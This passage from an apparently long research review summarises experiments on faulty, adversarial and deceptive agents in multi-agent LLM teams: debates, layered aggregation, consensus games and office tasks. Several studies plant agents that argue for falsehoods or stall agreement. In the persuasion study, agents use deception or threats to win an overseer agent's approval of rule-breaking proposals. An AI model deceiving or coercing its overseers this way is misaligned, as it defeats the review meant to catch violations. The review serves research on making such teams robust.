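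The ranking also changed with the benchmark. On BrowserART, the mesh refused 78.0% of harmful requests at the planning stage and completed fewer of them than a single agent did. On RedCode-Gen, the chain refused only 8.1% at that stage and completed 42.5%. The paper attributes the mesh's advantage in planning to its agents seeing the full task. An agent further down a chain may receive only a harmless-looking step, much as a coder may receive only the planner's faulty specification.

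Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted false information in teams where a planner split each of 108 realistic tasks among the agents and another agent wrote the final result. The false information reached the team through one agent's instructions, one agent's tools or a shared database. Across four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the average success rate fell from 87.5% to 67.7%, and the agents' messages became more misleading with each round. The planner also chose the network for each task, so these results cannot show whether a different network would have limited the damage.

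## Experiments with a wrong or dishonest member in a debate

In a debate, several agents answer the same question and then revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Suppose three agents must decide whether the shop charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. In the first round, each agent answers alone and explains its answer. In the second round, each receives the question again with all three earlier answers and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, either a program takes the majority vote or a judge, usually another language model, reads the arguments and decides.

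A wrong member leaves the team with one fewer correct vote, as in any majority decision, but in a debate it can also persuade members that started out right to adopt its answer.

### One adversary among three agents

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran three-round debates among three agents, using models that are now outdated. One agent was an adversary that received a wrong answer, instructions to convince the others of it, and a reminder in every round to stick to it. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU), medical entrance exams and Supreme Court cases.

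The accuracy of the final vote cannot show whether the adversary persuaded anyone. If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and replacing one with an adversary that persuades nobody still lowers this to 64%. Measuring the change in accuracy from the first round to the last removes this effect, because the adversary's vote is missing in both. Accuracy can also fall because honest agents confuse each other, so Amayuelas and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary is probably persuading other agents.

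These are the changes from the first round to the last, in points, with accuracy before the slash and agreement after it:

| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
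| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

The adversary gained supporters in every test except those with GPT-4o, where it lost them on all four tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on general knowledge still fell by 6 points, so some honest agents must have moved to wrong answers other than the adversary's. The adversary ran on the same model as its targets, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was harder to persuade or argued less convincingly for a falsehood.

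Agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back, even in debates of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA. Larger teams, of up to six agents, were more accurate, as expected when the adversary has a smaller share of the votes, but their accuracy fell about as much from round to round.

Amayuelas and colleagues also let the adversary draft several arguments and send the one that a separate model rated most convincing. The change in accuracy worsened by about 7 points on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. However, the adversary's gain in agreement, which the researchers used to test persuasiveness, shrank by 10 points on GPT-3.5 and hardly changed on GPT-4o, so it is doubtful that the selected arguments were more persuasive.

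### Weaker members that mean no harm

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, removed the malice and kept the wrong answers. They mixed GPT-4o-mini with two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and told every agent to answer as accurately as possible. Mistral-7B was much the weakest, with 34% on MMLU when it worked alone, compared with 56% for Llama and 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Each team of three debated for two rounds after its initial answers. The table compares a majority vote on the initial answers with a vote after the debate, in percent:

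| Team | Commonsense questions | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy sometimes fell even when two of the three agents were the stronger model. The clearest case is the team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 7 to 8 points on every task. A team of three Llama agents lost 3 to 4 points, so the Mistral agent accounts for only about half of the mixed team's loss. The losses with two GPT-4o-mini agents are too small to distinguish from chance, since each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 3 points.

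Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons across ten teams and three tasks. It lowered accuracy for all ten teams on commonsense questions but raised it for six of them in mathematics. This may be because agents can check a calculation step by step, while a commonsense question may have several defensible answers and offer little to check.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. Telling them that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these changes, and in many cases increased them.

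### How often answers change, and in which direction

An agent may also change its answer just because it was asked to think again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers used 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: seeing only its own earlier answer, seeing the others' answers as well, and seeing the others' answers with their reasons.

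Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% after seeing the others' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their reasons as well. Most of the changes in an ordinary debate might therefore have happened without any discussion.

The published counts make it possible to calculate the rates in each direction:

| | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
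|---|---|---|
| All answers, reconsidered alone | 452 of 1,918 (23.6%) | 727 of 3,282 (22.2%) |
| Answers that survived reconsideration, after seeing the others' answers | 295 of 1,466 (20.1%) | 349 of 1,811 (19.3%) |

The second row includes only changes to an answer that another agent had given. The two rates in each row are almost equal. Corrections outnumbered new errors because nearly two thirds of the answers to these disputed questions were initially wrong.

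This may explain much of the difference from Wynn and colleagues' result. Suppose a fifth of the right answers become wrong during a debate and a fifth of the wrong answers become right. If 80 out of 100 answers start out right, the agents lose 16 right answers and gain 4. If only 37 start out right, they lose about 7 and gain about 13. A team that usually answers correctly can therefore lose more right answers in a debate, even if its members are no more gullible than those of a weaker team.

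An agent also cannot adopt a right answer that nobody has proposed. About half of the wrong answers in the second row came from agents with no correct colleague. In the 920 cases where at least one colleague was right, the agent switched to the right answer 38% of the time. After Hao et al. adjusted for how many colleagues shared the agent's starting answer, agents adopted right answers 33% of the time and wrong ones 24% of the time, so the GPT-4o agents showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

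That ability did not improve the team's vote. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions whether the agents reconsidered alone or read each other's reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more text. Models varied widely in how often they changed their answers. When they reconsidered alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers to the disputed MMLU-Pro questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

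*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with three smaller recent models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Debate was about one point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But all three agents in a debate ended up with the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than agents that reconsidered alone. A developer who treats a unanimous vote as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate than before it.

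### Deceptive agents in layered teams

Some teams pass their work through layers instead of debating. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a design called Mixture of Agents, with three agents in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator. The second layer reads the first layer's output, and the aggregator reads only the second layer's output and writes the final answer.

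In the main test, the six agents read a long passage and wrote arguments about a multiple-choice question. The aggregator could not read the passage, so it had to rely on them. Honest agents also received the right answer. Wolf and colleagues planted two kinds of faulty agent. A misinformed agent had the same instructions as an honest one but received a wrong answer, which it took to be right. A deceptive agent argued for the wrong answer and against the right one, and did not have to stay within what the passage supported. With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, accuracy was:

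| Faulty agents out of six | Misinformed | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

With three deceptive agents, the team scored below the 46.2% that the aggregator scored alone. Three misinformed agents lowered the score far less, probably because they did not argue against the right answer.

The position of the faulty agents also mattered. Accuracy was 64.2% with three deceptive agents in the second layer, next to the aggregator, but 23.2% with all three in the first layer. This is surprising because the honest agents in the second layer had the right answer and should have been able to filter out the deception. Wolf and colleagues explain that deceptive agents in the second layer read truthful arguments from the first, which weakened their own arguments. When the researchers blocked them from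 reading those arguments, deceptive agents did more harm the closer they were to the aggregator.

A larger aggregator helped on this task. With one deceptive agent, accuracy was 71.8% when the aggregator was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 87.8% with 70 billion and 91.8% with 405 billion. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares the team's answers to open questions with GPT-4's, one deceptive agent cut the team's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what the 70-billion-parameter aggregator achieves on its own. The loss was similar for aggregators of every size.

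In a harder version of the reading task, each agent received a different part of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, one deceptive agent in the second layer reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Wolf and colleagues tested whether removing this agent was worthwhile even though its part of the passage would go unused. They did this by withholding its output from the aggregator.

According to the paper, accuracy rose by "between 15% and 45%". These are percentage points, because the underlying table gives differences of 0.152 to 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, accuracy would have risen from 44.3% to about 89.4%. That would recover 93% of the lost accuracy, and the missing information accounts for only the remaining 3.4 points.

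Removing a deceptive agent may hurt a team more in practice than it did in this experiment. The honest agents here apparently still knew the right answer, so they could argue for it without the missing part of the passage. If only the shop's planner had read the customer's request, the team would not know what to build after removing a deceptive planner. The test also assumes that the developer knows which agent is deceptive.

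### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested much newer models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. In three of their five environments, one agent asks an overseer agent to approve something the overseer has grounds to reject under the rules: a proposal that involves personal data, code with a security weakness, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. In the fourth, two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. In the fifth, two agents do research side by side, and one tries to draw the other towards an unproductive topic.

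The influencing agent had instructions to use persuasion (arguments and framing without lies), deception (false statements) or coercion (threats and penalties). The influencers in the first four environments included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4-mini. Smith and colleagues compared approval rates with those for an agent that made the same request without such instructions. These are the average increases in the three approval environments, in points:

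| Instruction | All runs | Only runs in which the agent made the attempt and kept to its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Repeated attempts probably contribute to all of these figures. The comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision, while an influencing agent could keep trying after a rejection, for up to four messages. An honest agent with the same number of attempts might also have won some approvals.

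Agents told to persuade without making things up still made false claims in 57% of runs, and those runs produced 62% of the approvals. Persuasion had about the same effect when Smith and colleagues excluded those runs, so honest argument alone seems to have had an effect.

Coercion often failed. It had no measurable effect on the data-protection reviews, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to attempt it in 95% of runs. Even when approval followed a threat, the threat may not have caused it. In the approval environments, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat and won approval in 18% of its runs, the same share as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. Overseers had more trouble setting aside false claims. In code reviews, they repeated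 claims from the influencing agent about how the software would run, which the agent had no way of knowing and the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted.

Persuasion had almost no average effect in the scheduling negotiations because two large effects cancelled out. The persuading agent got its preferred time in 36% of runs, compared with 3% without persuasion, but another 35% ended with no meeting. In many of these failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the persuading agent turned it down. A deceiving agent got its preferred time in 70% of runs, and only 13% ended without a meeting.

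In the research environment, which tested only persuasion, targets changed direction 21 points more often on average. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence another copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or no effect on any target.

### Conformity, persuasive arguments and misplaced trust

At least three mechanisms could be at work in these experiments. An agent may conform, meaning that it gives up its answer because others disagree. It may find an argument convincing. Or the members may do their part well while the aggregator or judge relies on the wrong one. Different changes to an experiment would reveal each of them:

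| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Show the others' answers without reasons | Agents still change, and more often when more colleagues disagree |
| Persuasive argument | Keep the others' answers but replace their reasons with irrelevant text | Agents change less often |
| Misplaced trust | Compare the members' last answers with the result | Most members are right but the result is wrong |

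Hao and colleagues ran the first of these tests. Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering them, 29.3% changed to a colleague's answer when the agent saw no reasons. In a separate test in which the researchers chose the four colleagues' answers, an agent was right 14% of the time when one colleague was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. An unsure agent has good reason to follow a majority, so this may not be blind conformity. But a majority can be weaker evidence than it appears if its members share the same mistakes.

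In that study, Hao and colleagues found 960 cases in which an agent adopted a colleague's bare answer and 487 in which it did so only after reading the colleague's reasons. Of those 487 changes, 166 were from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. The comparison is biased towards conformity, however, because it counts cases where either the answer or the reasons would have changed the agent's mind as responses to the bare answer.

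Batra and colleagues split the messages differently, showing an agent the other agents' answers alone, their reasons alone, or both. They measured how far each version shifted the probability the agent gave to a peer's answer. They conclude that most of the influence came from the reasons, although the balance differed between models. The two studies tested different models and measured different things, so neither establishes which mechanism is stronger in general.

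In another test, Batra and colleagues stopped agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65% of the time in a debate, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. Because an agent has often settled on its new answer before it writes an explanation, the explanation is unreliable evidence of why it changed. The test does not show whether agents conformed or were persuaded, because they had already read both the answers and the reasons.

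A model's trust in a source can also affect its response, separately from what the source writes. Batra and colleagues found that the same text influenced a model differently when they attributed it to that model instead of another agent. A stated record of past accuracy influenced all three models more than a professional title did. A faulty agent that can misreport its own record might therefore gain more influence than one that only claims to be an expert.

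The best evidence of misplaced trust comes from tests with a judge. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent explain a true answer neutrally while another defended a falsehood with confidence and emotion. A judge running on the same model chose between them and rated its own confidence, which the researchers used to weight the error rate. For example, a judge that picks the falsehood three times out of ten with a confidence of 0.9, and the truth seven times with a confidence of 0.6, has a weighted error rate of 2.7 / 6.9, or 39%, instead of 30%. Most of the five small models did best when each side wrote 90 to 120 words.

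Neither agent was allowed to reply, and the true answer was always written in the calm tone. The judge may have preferred the confident tone or may not have known the answer, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Having both agents write with equal confidence would show how much the tone contributed.

Several mechanisms were probably at work in Wolf and colleagues' teams. Their aggregator had no passage to check, so it had to rely on other agents' answers. But when all three deceptive agents were in the first layer, the aggregator read only the work of honest agents and was still right only 23% of the time. The deception must have affected what those honest agents wrote, and a better aggregator could have done little about that.

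### Whether a different kind of debate avoids the problem

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue, in reply to critics, that the failures depend on how the debate is set up. They compare three versions. In a competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned side and tries to win over a judge. In a consensus-seeking debate, the agents revise towards agreement, much as in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. In their own collaborative version, the agents supply evidence the other has missed, concede correct points, point out weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A program checks that the agents' quotations are exact.

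The task was to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Since the answer is yes or no, a competitive debate always forces one agent to defend the wrong side, much like a debate with a planted adversary. The scores below, averaged over ten runs, combine the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and give more weight to finding mistakes. The model named first in each pair also acted as the judge.

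| Debaters | Better agent alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Competitive debate scored 12 to 37 points below the collaborative version, so the set-up clearly matters. Consensus-seeking debate scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points below the collaborative version. Mistral Small scored 62.4 alone, and GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with this weaker partner in any of the three versions. This last result agrees with the findings of Wynn and colleagues.

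Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that both sides in a competitive debate may send messages that carry no information about the truth, so even an ideal judge may learn nothing. Their proof ranks competitive debate last and collaborative debate first, but that ranking comes partly from their definitions, because they assess competitive debate by the worst stable outcome for the judge and the other two formats by the best. An ideal judge would also ignore empty messages and do no worse than without a debate, so the argument does not explain why the real judges did so much worse.

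The collaborative version differs from the others in more than its incentives. For example, it skips the debate when both agents agree at the start. When Chen and colleagues added this rule to the competitive version, it improved but still scored lower than the collaborative version for every pair. The main limitation for teams with a dishonest member is that collaboration depends on agents following the instruction to be truthful, which an adversary would ignore. The program would catch an invented quotation but not a misleading argument based on a genuine one.

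## Games in which agents must agree on a number

Berdoz and colleagues tested agents that only had to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50, with no number worth more to them than another. This design avoids a problem with debates, where a wrong final answer may simply mean that the question was too hard.

### The rules and one round of play

Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, all agents propose a number at the same time and give a short public reason, and the software sends each proposal to everyone. All agents, including the Byzantine ones, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

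The result is invalid if the game stops before all honest agents share a number that one of them started with. If time runs out, the result is no consensus.

Suppose A, B, C and D are honest and E is Byzantine, so that stopping takes four votes out of five:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Vote after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | stop |
| B | 20 | 20 | stop |
| C | 20 | 20 | stop |
| D | 31 | 20 | continue |
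| E (Byzantine) | 44 | 31 | continue |

Before round 2, each agent receives a summary of round 1, its own current number and its private notes. A and D adopt 20 because it is the most common number, while E proposes 31 and calls it a fair compromise. All four honest agents now hold a valid number. But D votes to continue because it mistakes E for an honest agent that still disagrees, which gives E another round to disrupt the game. If D had kept 31 and voted to stop, the game would have ended with an invalid result.

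### Games without Byzantine agents

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games with only honest agents, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. The agents reached valid agreement in 41.6% of games. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% with the smaller, Qwen3-8B. It also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

Many of these games timed out. One agent's reluctance to stop cannot explain this, because stopping took only 3 votes out of 4, 6 out of 8 or 11 out of 16.

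### Games with one to four Byzantine agents

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games with each number of Byzantine agents. Even one Byzantine agent made valid agreement much rarer. Most failures were time-outs and few were invalid results, so Berdoz and colleagues conclude that Byzantine agents mainly damage liveness.

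The voting rule contributes to this. Byzantine agents count towards the total, but they have little reason to vote to stop, so the honest agents have to supply the votes. The last column shows how likely eight honest agents are to stop the game within 40 rounds if they already agree on a number but each votes to stop only half the time:

| Byzantine agents | Votes needed | Honest votes to spare | Chance of stopping |
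|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 0 | 14% |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 0 | 14% |

With three or four Byzantine agents, one honest agent that always votes to continue can block the result. Occasional votes to continue matter much less. If each honest agent votes to stop 90% of the time, all eight do so in 43% of rounds, and the game would probably end within a few rounds. The threshold also cannot explain the drop with a single Byzantine agent, because it can then be met even if two honest agents vote to continue.

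The instructions could affect all eight honest agents. Under one rule, *all* agents must propose the same number and vote to stop in order to win. Under the winning conditions further down, only the honest agents need to match, and two thirds of the group must vote to stop. An agent that follows the first rule will keep negotiating with a Byzantine agent that does not intend to agree. The separate voting instructions state that Byzantine agents may never agree, so it is unclear how much harm the first rule did. Counting the timed-out games in which all eight honest agents already held the same number would show how much of the stalling came from the vote.

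Berdoz and colleagues also told the Byzantine agents to stall. These agents win if time runs out without agreement, and their instructions describe voting to continue as "usually best". According to their main instructions, they lose if the game stops with all honest agents on the same number, even one that no honest agent started with. So the rarity of invalid results is weak evidence of how well the honest agents would resist an adversary that wanted them to agree on a wrong number.

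Groups also fail without a voting rule, so the rule does not fully explain the failures. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* used a similar game with 15 honest agents running on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the honest agents succeeded if they all ended on the same number, whatever it was. Some Byzantine agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Without Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed in 60% to 90% of games, depending on the settings. With six, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Each figure comes from only ten games, but the failure with six Byzantine agents is consistent. The honest agents agreed almost every time when software removed the most extreme proposals before they read them.

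### A fixed rule for the same messages

Ordinary code could produce agreement after the first round of Berdoz and colleagues' game by having every honest agent take the middle number on the list of proposals. These agents would all take the same number, since every agent receives the same list. The lists are identical because the software does not let a Byzantine agent send different numbers to different members. The 3f + 1 bound arises from the difficulty of handling agents that can do so.

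The middle number of the agents' proposals might not be valid. If the honest agents propose 5, 12, 20 and 31 and a Byzantine agent proposes 17, the middle number is 17, which no honest agent started with.

No other rule can guarantee validity in a group of this size either. If all the proposals are different, the rule has to choose one member's number, and that member could be a Byzantine agent behaving exactly like an honest one. A number is certain to be valid only if more members propose it than there are Byzantine agents. With 51 possible numbers and one Byzantine agent, it takes 52 proposals to guarantee that two match.

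Agents would still do fairly well with a lottery, in which each honest agent proposes its starting number and everyone adopts the proposal of one member drawn at random by the software. The result would be valid at least 8 times out of 9 (89%) with one Byzantine agent and at least 8 times out of 12 (67%) with four. Qwen3-14B groups with no Byzantine agents did about as well as the lottery would with four. The game therefore tests whether agents can settle on a common procedure by talking, and developers who only need agreement can supply the procedure in code.

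### Larger groups and newer models

In *AgentsNet* (2025), Grötschla, Müller and colleagues gave groups of 4, 8 and 16 honest agents the easier task of agreeing on 0 or 1, where either was acceptable. Each agent could write only to its neighbours in the network, but had enough rounds for information to travel between any two agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed every time, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, 67% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed in 85% of these tests but almost never in networks of 100 agents. The researchers noticed that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including errors about the network and poor strategies.

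Agents that follow the majority too weakly may never settle. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two opinions with nothing to favour either. One agent at a time read a list of everyone's opinions and chose again. For most models, the probability of choosing opinion A was close to

```
P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]
```

where m is A's lead as a share of the group and β measures the pull of the majority. If 30 of 50 agents favour A, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time, which only reproduces the existing split. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority tends to grow.

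For most models, β fell as groups grew, even though larger groups need a higher β to reach complete agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to agents' difficulty recognising a narrow majority in a long list, since they followed a three-to-one majority at every group size. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models counted about equally well in short and long lists, so simple miscounting may not be the reason.

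The newest evidence shows a large gap between models. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. Half would earn £0.20 if everyone chose red and £0.15 if everyone chose blue, and the other half had the opposite payoffs. Without unanimity nobody earned anything. The game ended as soon as all the colours matched, so a stop vote could not delay it. Agents saw only their neighbours' colours, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in this many games out of 30:

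| Network | Messages to neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few hubs with many links) | 30 | 28 |
| Small-world (clusters with some long links) | 30 | 23 |
| Nine linked groups of four | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while six open models from 2024 did so in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol went against the majority of its neighbours less often than the older models did, and it described the wider network in its messages. In the network of small groups, however, following the majority can preserve a disagreement, because each member of an all-red group sees mostly red even when the next group is all blue.

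*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on staffing plans. Each agent held one private fact, and nobody told the agents to agree. When four agents explained their proposals, they ended up close together in 92.9% of runs, compared with 8.8% when they exchanged only numbers. In a harder version, six agents had to recognise a duplicate contract and a cancelled one. Even with explanations, they agreed in only 41.7% of runs, although their median answer was right in 68.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups agreed and were right in all 40 of their runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol groups did both in 5 of 40.

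Poor agreement among honest agents is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, though how well current models agree still depends on the task and the network. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Gao included a Byzantine agent, so the effect that Berdoz and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B remains untested on these newer models.

### Adversaries with other strategies

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested models up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Stag Hunt. Four players each announce a choice in one word, stag or hare, and then choose. If all four choose stag, each earns 10. A player that chooses hare earns 3, and one that chooses stag when any other player chooses hare earns nothing.

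One Byzantine agent announced stag and always chose hare. This made unanimity impossible, so the group's success rate was necessarily 0%. The honest agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually switched to hare for the rest of the game, which was sensible because it gave them a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B usually kept trying to cooperate.

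A second Byzantine agent chose hare only half the time. If the honest agents had always chosen stag, the group would have succeeded in about 50% of rounds, but it succeeded in 12%. Most of the additional failures came from honest agents that no longer trusted the announcements.

An adversary can also try to change what a group agrees on. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) started groups of 24 or 48 agents with a shared name for something, then added a minority committed to another name. When the minority was large enough, the group dropped its original name and agreed on the minority's instead. Berdoz and colleagues' Byzantine agents had little reason to pursue this kind of outcome.

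### The cost of warning agents

In the games without Byzantine agents, Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when their instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, and 75.4% of the time when the instructions did not. The groups without the warning also took half as long. Berdoz and colleagues infer that a warning about adversaries can, alone, harm liveness.

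However, instead of the warning, the second version told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from this reassurance. A third version that did not mention honesty would separate the effect of the reassurance from that of the warning. Any benefit of the warning could appear only in games with a real adversary.

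El Mir and colleagues found a similar effect when they limited which announcements each player could see. In a ring, where players saw only their two neighbours' announcements, all four chose stag in 5% of rounds if they knew about the limit and in 100% if they did not. In a star, the figures were 0% and 80%. The researchers suspect that players who know about the limit worry about what the unseen players intend. But the wording that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players, so a player could assume it had heard from everyone. Even when every player saw all the announcements, this wording raised cooperation from 70% to 100%.

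In Gao's experiments with changing teams, announcing a change did not consistently help. When a member that had explained its proposals left, the remaining agents agreed on the correct answer in 32 of 48 runs if they were told about the departure and in 41 of 48 if they were not. When a member joined late or restarted, teams succeeded slightly more often if the change was announced (77 of 96 runs) than if it was not (72 of 96). These differences could easily be chance, because each combination of model, task and condition was run only once.

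## Errors that were not planted: benchmark runs, failure records and live systems

When researchers plant a fault, they know which agent was wrong and when. Teams also fail at ordinary work without planted faults. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in a scaling study, released in December 2025 and later revised, that compares a single agent with four kinds of team: independent, decentralized, centralized and hybrid.

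### Five designs with the same budget

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and a benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. All nine ran in the five designs on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. The other 80 came from two benchmarks on which only eight models ran, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7.

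Every design had the same instructions and tools and about the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. A team's discussions therefore use tokens that could have gone to the task. The single agent spread its budget over 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn, while the centralized team spread it over 27.7 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. A team with a larger budget might do better than these results suggest.

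The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Some scores are approximate because Kim and colleagues report them only as percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Failure ratio, independent | Failure ratio, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
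| Office work | 62.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 0.99 | 1.10 |

The task mattered more than the team's design. Every kind of team beat the single agent at financial analysis, where agents could separately study a company's filings, news and operations, but did much worse than the single agent at planning in Minecraft. A single agent can make a wall there in three turns by looking up the recipe, arranging the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages.

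Centralized teams failed less often than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, which broadly agrees with the ranking that Huang and colleagues found with planted faults. The exception was command-line work, where each configuration had only 20 tasks, so the gap could be due to chance.

### Why error amplification is 17.2 on one measure and about 1.2 on another

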